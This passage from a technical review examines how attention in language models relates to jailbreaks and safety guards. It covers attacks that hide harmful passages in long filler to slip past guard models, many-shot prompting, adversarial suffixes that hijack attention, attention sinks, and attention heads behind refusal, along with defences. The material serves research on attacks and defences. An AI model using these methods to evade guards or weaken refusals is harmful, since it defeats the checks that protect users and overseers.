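The example makes dilution look more severe than it usually is. Scores enter the softmax as exponents, so a modestly higher score for the tokens that matter can offset a lot of filler. A single token receives half of the attention against $n$ equally scored filler tokens if its score exceeds theirs by $\ln n$. That lead is 5.5 for 250 filler tokens and 10.4 for 32,000, so it less than doubles while the filler grows 128-fold.

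Heads also differ in $Z_{\text{old}}$, since some give very high scores to the first token or to the template markers. In a head with $Z_{\text{old}} = 1{,}000$, the same 32,000 filler tokens would leave every old share at 76% of its former size. The extra learned term in gpt-oss's softmax similarly limits the relative drop, because it is part of the denominator from the start.

Adding text also changes the attention scores themselves. After the first layer, the vector at the attending position already contains information from the added text, so its query differs. In most models, scores also depend on the distance between tokens, which added text can increase. These changes can strengthen or weaken dilution, so their effect has to be measured.

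### A passage buried in harmless text

The most detailed measurements come from guard models, which label messages as safe or unsafe so that software can block the unsafe ones. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guards, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. The share of safe passages correctly labelled hardly changed on average, so the added errors were mainly missed harmful content.

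In six of the guards, Chen and colleagues also recorded attention from the last input position, where the model produces its verdict. Averaged over heads and layers, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. That attention shifted to the filler, while attention to the template and system text mostly fell only a little. The passage's share would have fallen far more if the guards had attended equally to every token.

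Longer inputs might also reduce detection for reasons unrelated to dilution, so as a control the researchers replaced the filler with copies of the unsafe passage. Attention to the passage no longer fell with length and was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. Detection still fell, from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore lowered detection by about 18 percentage points, compared with 51 when the added text was harmless. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the dilution explanation, because repetition also gives a guard more chances to notice the passage.

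The loss varied widely between guards. WildGuard-7B detected 86.4% of unsafe passages in the shortest inputs but only 0.1% in the longest, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell from 83.7% to 68.9%. The cushioning term in its softmax might help explain its smaller drop, but Chen and colleagues did not analyse the model's attention.

The passage's remaining attention came from relatively few heads. The 5% of heads that attended to it most supplied between 28% and 52% of the total, depending on the guard. Chen and colleagues measured selectivity as the attention per token on the passage divided by the attention per token on the filler:

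$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}} / n_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

where $A$ is a head's total attention to a stretch of text and $n$ is the number of tokens in it. A head with $\sigma = 1$ makes no distinction. The most selective heads kept a value far above 1 at every length, so they could still pick out the passage even as its total share shrank. The general-purpose models from which developers had built the guards ranked their heads similarly by attention to the passage. Safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads instead of creating new ones.

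Two further experiments tested whether attention to the passage affects the verdict. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the six guards detected 47.8% of unsafe passages. Hiding all the filler raised detection to 70.2%. When the researchers hid the passage instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards still answered "unsafe" in 24.0% of cases. Some correct verdicts on long inputs may therefore be coincidental, with the guard answering "unsafe" without having detected the passage.

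In the other experiment, they increased attention to the passage in the most selective 5% of heads. Multiplying it by eight, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1, raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. The selective heads evidently contribute to detection, but the gain recovered only a small part of the loss. The change affected only the last position, and by then the filler may already have weakened the passage's influence elsewhere in the network.

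### From detection to refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a chat model has to notice that it is harmful and then decline it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested the first step in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones made the models miss more harmful sentences and mislabel more harmless ones. The models still estimated fairly well how many harmful sentences a list contained, but they had difficulty identifying which ones they were. This design doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, since each added harmless sentence increases both.

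*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often models gave harmful answers when 80 harmful requests from HarmBench were combined with long, harmless passages on related subjects. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B refused less often as the text grew longer, but the attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. Long inputs can also make a model worse at answering requests.

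On Llama-3.1-8B, filler made of unrelated web page code had much less effect than filler related to the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to related text, which therefore draws more attention away from the request. Under the softmax rule, 1,000 tokens with exponentiated scores of 0.1 receive ten times as much attention as 1,000 tokens with exponentiated scores of 0.01. But the researchers did not measure attention, and related text could also work by making the request look like part of an ordinary reading task.

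*LongGuard* found a small effect in the opposite direction for guards, whose detection rate for unsafe passages was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was on a related subject than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to risk. The two results are compatible if related filler both draws attention away from a passage and makes its subject more salient, and the balance between these effects differs between guards and chat models.

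Shah and colleagues also found that the same request succeeded more often at the start of a long input than at the end. They suggest this is because nearby tokens have a stronger influence and because refusals in safety training usually come directly after the request. The softmax rule doesn't explain the difference, since the last position attends to the same tokens in either order. The researchers recommend that software place the user's request after any long document.

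A reasoning model can produce the diluting text itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested s1-32B on 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a minimum, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. In another experiment, on Qwen3-14B, they put a harmless puzzle before each request and varied the length of the model's reasoning about the puzzle from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the component of the residual stream along the refusal direction shrank for harmful requests and stayed fairly stable for harmless ones.

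Zhao and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-14B from the last token of the response back to the prompt, and divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle. This ratio fell between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning. They call the process refusal dilution, but simple dilution would have left the ratio unchanged, since both passages were there from the start and would have lost attention in the same proportion. The keys of the prompt's tokens stayed the same, because those tokens come before the reasoning and cannot attend to it. So either the query at the last position changed, or the growing distance affected the two passages differently. The query probably matched the puzzle's tokens more closely because the model was in the middle of solving it.

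The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. Struppek and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was far safer with its reasoning stage than without it, and OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety rules. When Zhao and colleagues ran their full attack on GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These differences are small for a test with 50 requests, and the success rate did not rise steadily with effort.

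### When repetition misleads a guard

Repeating a harmful message can sometimes get it past a guard model. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small guard models on 100 malicious prompts, repeating each prompt to see whether the verdict changed. Five of the guards eventually labelled at least some of the prompts harmless, typically after several thousand tokens. Across those five, the share of prompts affected ranged from 8% to 92%. Dilution alone cannot explain this, because every copy contains the same evidence of harm.

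He and colleagues measured how evenly the guard Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M spread its attention. They used the normalised entropy

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log a_i$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. It is 1 when all tokens receive equal attention and 0 when one token receives everything. Within the first few repetitions, it fell from about 0.95 to as low as 0.3. Attention had become concentrated on a few recurring positions, the opposite of what happens when filler spreads it thinly.

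This seems to contradict the control experiment in *LongGuard*, where repeating the passage largely preserved detection. However, *LongGuard* tested guards with 4 to 20 billion weights, while those in *Overflip* had 22 to 596 million. Many of the *Overflip* guards had also been trained mainly on inputs of up to 512 tokens. Even the larger guards lost 18 points with repeated passages, so the two results may differ mainly in the size of the drop.

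He and colleagues blame a method of encoding position that treats many long distances as the same. Their results support this only weakly. Of the three guards they name as using the method, one changed its verdict on 8% of prompts, fewer than either of the other two affected guards. They also inferred the encoding from the models' behaviour instead of checking documentation. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M as well, with a rate of 92% in one place and 71 of 92 prompts in another.

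A message that gets past a guard still has to work on the chat model behind it. Harmless padding got all 92 prompts past this guard, but the chat model, GPT-4.1 Mini, then accepted only 28 of those it had accepted in their original form. Repetition got 71 prompts past the guard, and the corresponding count was 41. Padding often led the chat model to misinterpret the request.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

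Many-shot jailbreaking also relies on long inputs, but it has little to do with lost attention. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the actual request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that Claude 2.0 resisted prompts with five such exchanges but consistently gave harmful responses to prompts with 256.

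Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. On this account, the examples work because the model attends to them and continues the pattern, whereas the dilution account holds that added text matters only because it takes attention from the request.

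Anil and colleagues found that the effect of $n$ examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $K$ is a floor. With invented values of $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, four examples give a typical probability of 1.8% and 256 examples give 61%. Models followed the same kind of law when they learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. This is good evidence for in-context learning, though it doesn't prove that the internal mechanism is the same in both cases.

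Safety training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ largely unchanged, even when the researchers trained specifically on many-shot attacks. If $C$ doubles to 16 in the example, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. Larger models tended to have a higher $\alpha$, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. A warning placed before and after the prompt worked better than extra training. In one test with 205 examples, it cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, but the researchers had not checked how it affected ordinary use.

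The two explanations differ on what the added text has to contain. Anil and colleagues asked a model for help with deception after showing it examples from other categories of harm. Examples about discrimination alone failed, while examples from many categories worked about as well as examples of deception. If only the number of tokens mattered, the discrimination examples should have worked too.

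Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found evidence that the length of a prompt matters more than what fills it. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and tested versions of Llama and Qwen on 50 harmful requests. At a given length, it made little difference whether the prompt contained many short examples or fewer long ones. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers, a single exchange repeated hundreds of times, and meaningless placeholder text all worked at least as well as harmful questions and answers.

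Harmless exchanges don't rule out learning from examples, because they still show an assistant answering every question. Meaningless prose is a better test because it contains no such pattern, and its success is hard to explain by that kind of learning. However, most of these experiments also included an instruction designed to undermine safety training. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted, and success rates rose mainly near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened another jailbreak more than it created one.

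Simple dilution doesn't explain all of Kim and colleagues' results either. If it did, attack success would rise steadily with length, but in many cases it peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With continuous prose, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the format of the text evidently matters as well as its length.

Training may explain part of the disagreement. Before instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples but not after harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. After instruction training, harmful examples had less effect than before and harmless ones had more. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so the harmful examples may have triggered a defence that the harmless text did not. The content of the examples would then seem to matter less than it did for the older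 Claude model.

Even a guard model can follow the examples it is supposed to judge. When Chen and colleagues gave many-shot prompts to YuFeng-XGuard-8B, 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. They attribute this to the examples taking over the guard's behaviour. Diluted attention would more naturally produce wrong verdicts than invalid ones.

### Shorter pieces and sharper attention

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to counter dilution in guards without retraining them. The simpler one splits a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is. In a short piece, a harmful passage shares attention with much less filler. The other method divides the attention scores in the most selective heads by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, which gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of attention.

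To see how this sharpening can work in the earlier example, suppose the request is a single token with an exponentiated score of 6, and the rest of the original text is four tokens with 1 each. Dividing the scores by $\tau = 0.5$ squares these exponentiated values. The request's value rises to 36, the other four tokens still total 4, and the total for the 32,000 filler tokens drops from 320 to 3.2. The request's share therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.83. If a filler token scored highest, sharpening would increase that token's share instead.

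For both methods, the researchers chose the settings by input length and kept any initial verdict of "unsafe". The table gives averages for the six guards on the held-out part of the test set. It reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe inputs detected with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and the number of tokens processed relative to a single ordinary check.

| Method | F1 for unsafe inputs | False alarms on safe inputs | Cost, shortest to longest inputs |
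|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 64.9% | 16.9% | 1 |
| Splitting | 82.0% | 29.4% | 1.44 to 2.94 |
| Sharpening | 76.4% | 21.9% | 1.48 to 1.76 |

Splitting an input causes more false alarms because each piece can trigger one. If each piece had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an input of 512 pieces would trigger at least one about 40% of the time. With 64-word pieces, the guards wrongly flagged 75% of the longest safe inputs, so the researchers' procedure used larger pieces at that length. Splitting can also separate parts of a message that are harmful only in combination. Sharpening avoids this problem but requires access to the guard's internal attention scores, so developers who use a guard through a text-only service can't apply it.

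## What optimised suffixes do to attention

A GCG suffix typically has only about 20 tokens, but under softmax it could take as much attention as a long document if its tokens have high enough scores. Several studies have examined whether adversarial suffixes do this and whether it explains their success.

A token can attend only to what comes before it, so a suffix doesn't change the vectors of the request. It can influence only the template tokens that follow it and then the answer.

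### The path through the template tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined which of these positions matter. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Google's small model Gemma2-2B and combined each with 741 harmful instructions, making nearly 900,000 prompts. Some suffixes were more universal than others, meaning they worked for far more instructions. The large number of prompts let the researchers look for differences inside the model between the more and less universal suffixes.

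The first experiment used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions while the rest of the model runs as usual. Almost all the attacks failed when the last template tokens could not attend to the suffix. The answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but that was evidently not enough for most of the attacks to succeed.

A knockout can show that a path is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Activation patching comes closer to testing sufficiency. It copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another to see whether the outcome changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied it to 300 matched pairs of prompts, and the results again pointed to the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens. They call this mechanism shallow because it depends on a few positions right before the answer.

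This agrees with other findings about refusal. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction at these same template tokens, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the processing up to the last template token largely determines whether a model refuses or complies, an attacker only needs to change that processing.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared the model's internal vector at the last template token with and without an optimised suffix. It broke the vector down into features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable concepts. The suffix shifted safety-related features towards their opposites before the model wrote anything. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, so the model may partly treat the meaningless string as an encoded message.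 The comparison doesn't show which shifts, if any, caused the jailbreak.

### Measuring a suffix's contribution

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what it takes from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore used a dominance score, which also takes account of the content. In a given layer, token $j$ contributes the following vector to position $i$:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{(h)}\, W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$$

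where $h$ runs over the heads, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the value vector and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The layer's whole attention output at that position is $c_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$. The score for a passage $T$ is based on the dot product of its contribution with this total. Expressed as a share, it is

$$D_i(T) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in T} c_{ij}\right) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

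The shares of all the passages add up to 1, and a passage that pushes against the total has a negative share.

In an invented example with a single head, a template token attends to three pieces of text.

| Text | Attention weight | Vector before weighting | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.01 |
| Request | 0.1 | (10, −12) | (1, −1.2) | 0.25 |
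| Suffix | 0.3 | (10, 4) | (3, 1.2) | 0.74 |

The first token receives most of the attention but adds almost nothing to the result because its vector is so short. The suffix receives half as much attention but supplies about three quarters of the result.

GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the measured dominance of other suffixes at the template tokens, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B and 0.62 in a Qwen2.5 model. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality, so other factors must explain much of what makes a suffix universal. The correlation also doesn't show that dominance causes universality.

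A further experiment provides better evidence of a causal link. It changed GCG's objective so that the search also favoured suffixes to which the template tokens attended strongly. In some cases the resulting suffixes were up to five times as universal, without extra computation. However, the modified search also chose different tokens, so the suffixes may have differed in other ways that helped them.

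### Shrinking the largest contributions

The same researchers used the finding to build a defence that requires no retraining. While the model runs, software ranks user tokens' contributions to the template tokens by attention score and shrinks the top 1%. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, says in its summary *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack* that the method can shrink these contributions to a tenth of their size.

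On three models, this defence cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%. The models lost roughly 2 points or less on tests of ordinary usefulness. Since the defence leaves the suffix in place and changes only its influence, the result also supports the proposed explanation of how the attacks work.

The researchers tested 1,500 prompts prepared in advance and report no adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat this defence. Someone with the model's weights could run the search with the defence switched on and keep only suffixes that still work. If the top 1% of contributions supply 70% of a suffix's influence, shrinking them to a tenth leaves 37% of that influence. If the influence were spread evenly, the top 1% would supply only 1% of it, and the same shrinking would leave more than 99%. The test doesn't show whether a search could find such a suffix, so the low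 success rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

A related experiment on image attacks increased attention to the system prompt instead of reducing the attacker's influence. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) added 2.0 to the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens in Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text. This multiplies their exponentiated scores by about 7.4, so a 5% share of attention would become 28%. With the same adversarial images, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 26%. The paper concludes that the attack needs to suppress attention to the system prompt. However, extra attention to safety instructions might make a model refuse more often even if the attack worked in some other way.

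### Less attention for the request

A suffix might succeed because of what it contributes, or because it takes attention away from the request and the system message. In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) measured attention from the answer's tokens back to each part of the input during a GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only the last layer. Attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate. Attention to the request and the system message generally fell, most clearly in the first 50 steps.

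These curves are correlated, but both could rise simply because the search was making progress. The researchers therefore added attention to the suffix to the search objective, much as Ben-Tov and colleagues later did. Across seven open models, this raised the average success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 64.3% to 70.6%. When they built a single suffix for 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, the average rose more, from 80.3% to 91.7%. If a suffix attracts attention whatever the request is, its success may depend less on the request's wording. That would explain why attention seems to matter more for universal suffixes than for those built for a single request.

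An attack can also fail if it draws too much attention away from the request. *AttnGCG* compared its method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts.

| Attack | Attention score of the request | Success, keyword judge | Success, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.046 | 51% | 48% |
| AttnGCG | 0.042 | 60% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 0.012 | 56% | 35% |

The model attended to the request far less under AutoDAN than under the other attacks. AutoDAN's success rate was nearly as high as AttnGCG's when measured by keyword matching, but much lower when GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers suggest that a model that attends too little to a request may agree to it and then write something irrelevant. Attackers therefore need the model to attend to the request enough to answer it, but not so much that it refuses.

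*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) reports that attention slips away from the unsafe request in many kinds of jailbreak, not only those that use optimised suffixes. *Attention Eclipse* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) raised the success rate of an existing attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 67.9% to 91.2% by manipulating attention. According to *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), the method splits the prompt into fragments, strengthens attention between them and weakens attention to the adversarial suffix. The weaker attention to the suffix seems to be part of why the attack works.

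This method did not make the attack worse, as it should have if more attention to a suffix always helped. The two findings are compatible if the attack needs the template tokens to attend to the suffix, but the suffix interferes later, while the model writes its answer. The irrelevant answers to AutoDAN's prompts fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### Why models have attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention even though they carry little meaning. The most common one is the first token of the input. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found sinks across a range of left-to-right language models, including small ones, even when the input was random tokens. Sinks emerge during pretraining, before any safety training.

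An ordinary softmax cannot give every token zero weight, even when nothing in the text is relevant. If a head gives ten tokens a score of −5 each, every token receives a weight of 0.1, the same as if every score were +5. The head therefore still mixes information from those tokens into its output. It can avoid this by giving most of its attention to a token with a very short value vector, like the first token in the dominance example.

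Gu and colleagues found that in the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. The token received high attention scores because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. They compare an attention sink to a bias term that stores surplus attention and adds little to the output.

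To test whether softmax was responsible, they trained models that used a sigmoid instead:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}\, v_j$$

Each weight now depends only on its own score. A token with a score of −5 gets a weight of about 0.007 regardless of the other tokens' scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Attention sinks did not emerge in these models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters.

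Softmax only partly explains attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that sinks were less obvious in models trained with small learning rates, and that changes to the training data or objective could move them away from the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components. Models that lack any one of these components still develop sinks, so a fix for one architecture may do nothing for another.

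Attention sinks can cause failures that don't involve adversarial suffixes. A language model told to repeat a single word many times often drifts into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, link this failure to attention sinks and note that ordinary users can trigger it.

### Suffix tokens that become sinks

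*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it reduced success by up to 84%.

Both figures are relative changes, and "up to" means they are the largest effects, not typical ones. An increase of 276% multiplies the success rate by 3.76, so the starting rate must have been below 27%. A rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 75%. A fall of 84% would take a rate of 60% to just under 10%. Because the researchers changed the sinks' influence directly, their results are better evidence of causation than the rising curves in *AttnGCG*.

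The paper proposes that each sink token in the suffix changes the residual stream along the refusal direction in a way that weakens refusal, and that these changes accumulate from layer to layer. For example, if a harmful request produces a component of 6 along that direction and the suffix removes 0.25 in each of 20 layers, only 1 remains.

Although sinks have been found to add little to the output, a small contribution can still matter if it points in the same direction in many layers. The sinks in a suffix may also have longer value vectors than the first token does, since the search selects tokens for their effect on the answer.

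Attention explains how a suffix gains influence, but not why that influence makes the model more likely to comply. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing the Unseen* that suffixes may carry meaningful features that override safety training. They found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data alone can introduce features with the same effect. This account is compatible with hijacking, because a feature in the suffix still has to reach the template tokens to affect the answer. A suffix also doesn't have to hide the harm in a request, since Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that internal signals of harm can persist during an attack.

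### Jailbreaks that attract little attention

Some added tokens weaken refusal even though they seem to receive little attention. End-of-sequence tokens, which mark where a text stops, are one example. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that adding these tokens to a harmful question could make older chat models answer it.

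The tests used 128 harmful questions. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 19 variants produced an answer that passed both a keyword check and a check by ChatGPT. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Question alone | With end-of-sequence tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) | 0% | 71.1% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 5.5% |
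| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0.8% |

The extra attempts account for some of the difference, but adding text does not by itself explain the effect. In a separate test on Gemma-2B, end-of-sequence tokens made another jailbreak more effective, while common words, rare tokens and padding tokens made it less effective.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, end-of-sequence tokens received much less attention than GCG tokens, but they still moved the model's internal vectors for harmful questions towards those for harmless ones. Yu and colleagues think the vector for an end-of-sequence token lies near the boundary between the two groups and pulls any prompt towards that boundary. This might explain why the number of end-of-sequence tokens had an erratic effect. Adding one more sometimes brought the refusal back.

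These results count against the idea that a jailbreak must take a large share of attention, but the attention comparison covers only one of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads. In that head, the attention output for end-of-sequence tokens was also low, so larger value vectors did not make up for the low weights. Other heads could still have attended strongly to these tokens. The success rates overstate the practical threat, because a company that hosts a model can remove end-of-sequence tokens from users' messages.

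Adversarial text placed before a request may be another exception. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tested GCG strings as both prefixes and suffixes on models with about 7 billion weights. According to Promptfoo's *Token Position Jailbreak*, a summary of the study, successful prefixes often received little attention in the deeper layers. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate was 83% with suffixes alone and 99% when success in either position counted.

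Unlike a suffix, an adversarial prefix can change the vectors of the request's tokens, because those tokens come after it and can attend to it in the early layers. The template tokens may then pick up the prefix's effect from the request tokens without attending much to the prefix itself. If so, a defence that checks only for strong attention from the template tokens to the adversarial text would miss the attack.

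### Small models and one kind of attack

The evidence for hijacking comes mainly from GCG and similar searches, and other jailbreaks may work differently. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal vectors whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on but did not generalise well to others. A role-play prompt and a GCG suffix may therefore produce harmful answers through largely different internal changes.

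Most of the models in these studies are also small. Ben-Tov and colleagues built their main collection on a model with about 2 billion weights, and the others in their original experiments had at most 8 billion. Promptfoo also lists a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 among the models tested, which is still far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Other differences may matter more than size. The extra term in gpt-oss's softmax already lets a head attend to almost nothing, so the model may rely less on sinks that a suffix could imitate. It also reasons before it answers, so a suffix that changes the last template tokens would still have to affect what the model concludes many tokens later.

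## Which attention heads support refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads. If only a few of them mattered for refusal, jailbreaks would be easier to explain and perhaps to prevent. Researchers test this by disabling or altering heads and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers. Three studies found that a small share of heads has a large effect, but in another, removing 20 heads barely reduced refusals. Much of this conflict may come from which heads the researchers chose and how they altered them.

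### A few heads with a large effect

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered single heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They scored each head by how much altering it shifted the model's next-token probabilities for a harmful request. To find heads that mattered across a set of requests, they measured how much altering a head changed the model's internal vectors.

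Flattening a head makes it attend equally to every token it can see, but the head still writes to the residual stream. Zeroing a head shrinks its output to almost nothing. On Llama-2, flattening the single top-ranked head raised the attack success rate by 58 or 63 percentage points, depending on the set of requests, and flattening three heads raised it by up to 72 points. Zeroing between one and five heads changed the rate by at most 3 points.

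However, Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each kind of alteration, and the two top tens barely overlapped. The comparison therefore doesn't show what zeroing would do to the heads for which flattening worked so well. Zeroing was also far more effective when they chose the heads separately for each request. Zeroing four heads this way raised the success rate by 24 points on one set of requests and 45 on the other. On Vicuna, the difference between the methods was smaller, and zeroing did slightly better than flattening on one set.

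Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by their contribution to the refusal direction. For each request, they measured the component of every head's output along that direction at the last token, then masked the highest-ranked heads. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, masking a moderate number of heads greatly increased the share of harmful answers. In one example, masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, led Llama-3-8B to give a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. With around 200 heads masked, answers became too short or incoherent to judge.

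This ranking uses the component's absolute size, so a head that pushes against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. Masking a head that pushes against refusal should make refusal more likely, so the method may overstate how many heads an intervention has to remove.

Yin, Han and Li examined how successful attacks affect individual heads. They traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer through each head's value and output matrices, which gave each head its own direction. Some heads were active along their own directions for plain harmful requests but much less active during successful attacks. Llama-3-8B had 21 such heads and Llama-2-7B had 20, with more than 60% of them in the first four layers. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off for a meaningful change. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the Llama-3-8B count to 7, and raising it to 0.6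 increases the count to 45.

The researchers then gave the models harmful requests without any attack and shifted the outputs of these heads away from refusal. Altering eight heads raised the attack success rate from 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3-8B and to 81.6% on Llama-2-7B. When they altered about 20 random heads instead, the rates were 4.0% and 10.2%. On Llama-3-70B, altering eight heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to reach 97%. But the larger model has 5,120 heads, so the share of heads needed was about 0.8% in both Llama-3 models.

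### Twenty heads removed and at most one refusal lost

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda selected heads by how much they attend to the system prompt, which told the model to refuse harmful requests. Their score for a head is

$$S = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in P} a_{ij}$$

where $O$ is the set of answer positions, $P$ is the set of system prompt positions and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. A head that attends only to the system prompt while the model writes its answer has a score of 1.

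They zeroed up to 20 of the highest-scoring heads in each of three models and tested each model on 50 harmful requests. Before the change, Mistral-7B refused 39 of the requests, Llama-3-8B refused 49 and Gemma-2-9B refused all 50. With the heads zeroed, Mistral and Llama each refused one fewer, and Gemma still refused all 50.

In a second experiment, Srivastava and Panda redirected attention instead of removing heads. They placed five optimised tokens before the user's message to draw attention away from the system prompt in the three layers where high-scoring heads were most concentrated. This made Mistral comply with 36% of 200 harmful requests, Llama with 30% and Gemma with 1%. They suggest that the rest of the network compensates for a missing head, but that a redirected head continues to write to the residual stream, and later layers use its misleading output as if it were normal.

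Gemma's 20 highest-scoring heads were spread over 14 layers, so an attack on three layers missed most of them. In Llama, nine of the top 20 were in the first layer. This difference might explain why Gemma resisted the attack, but the three models also differ in their training data, tokenisers and safety training.

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Zeroing made a fixed change to 20 heads, while the redirection targeted whole layers using optimised tokens, which could also affect the rest of the model. A preliminary test with ten requests compared tokens optimised only to raise the probability of a compliant answer with tokens that targeted attention in the three layers. Both kinds worked four times on Mistral, but on Llama only the tokens that targeted attention worked, three times. Redirected attention therefore seems to be a better explanation for Llama than for Mistral.

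### Possible reasons for the conflict

| Study | How it chose heads | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
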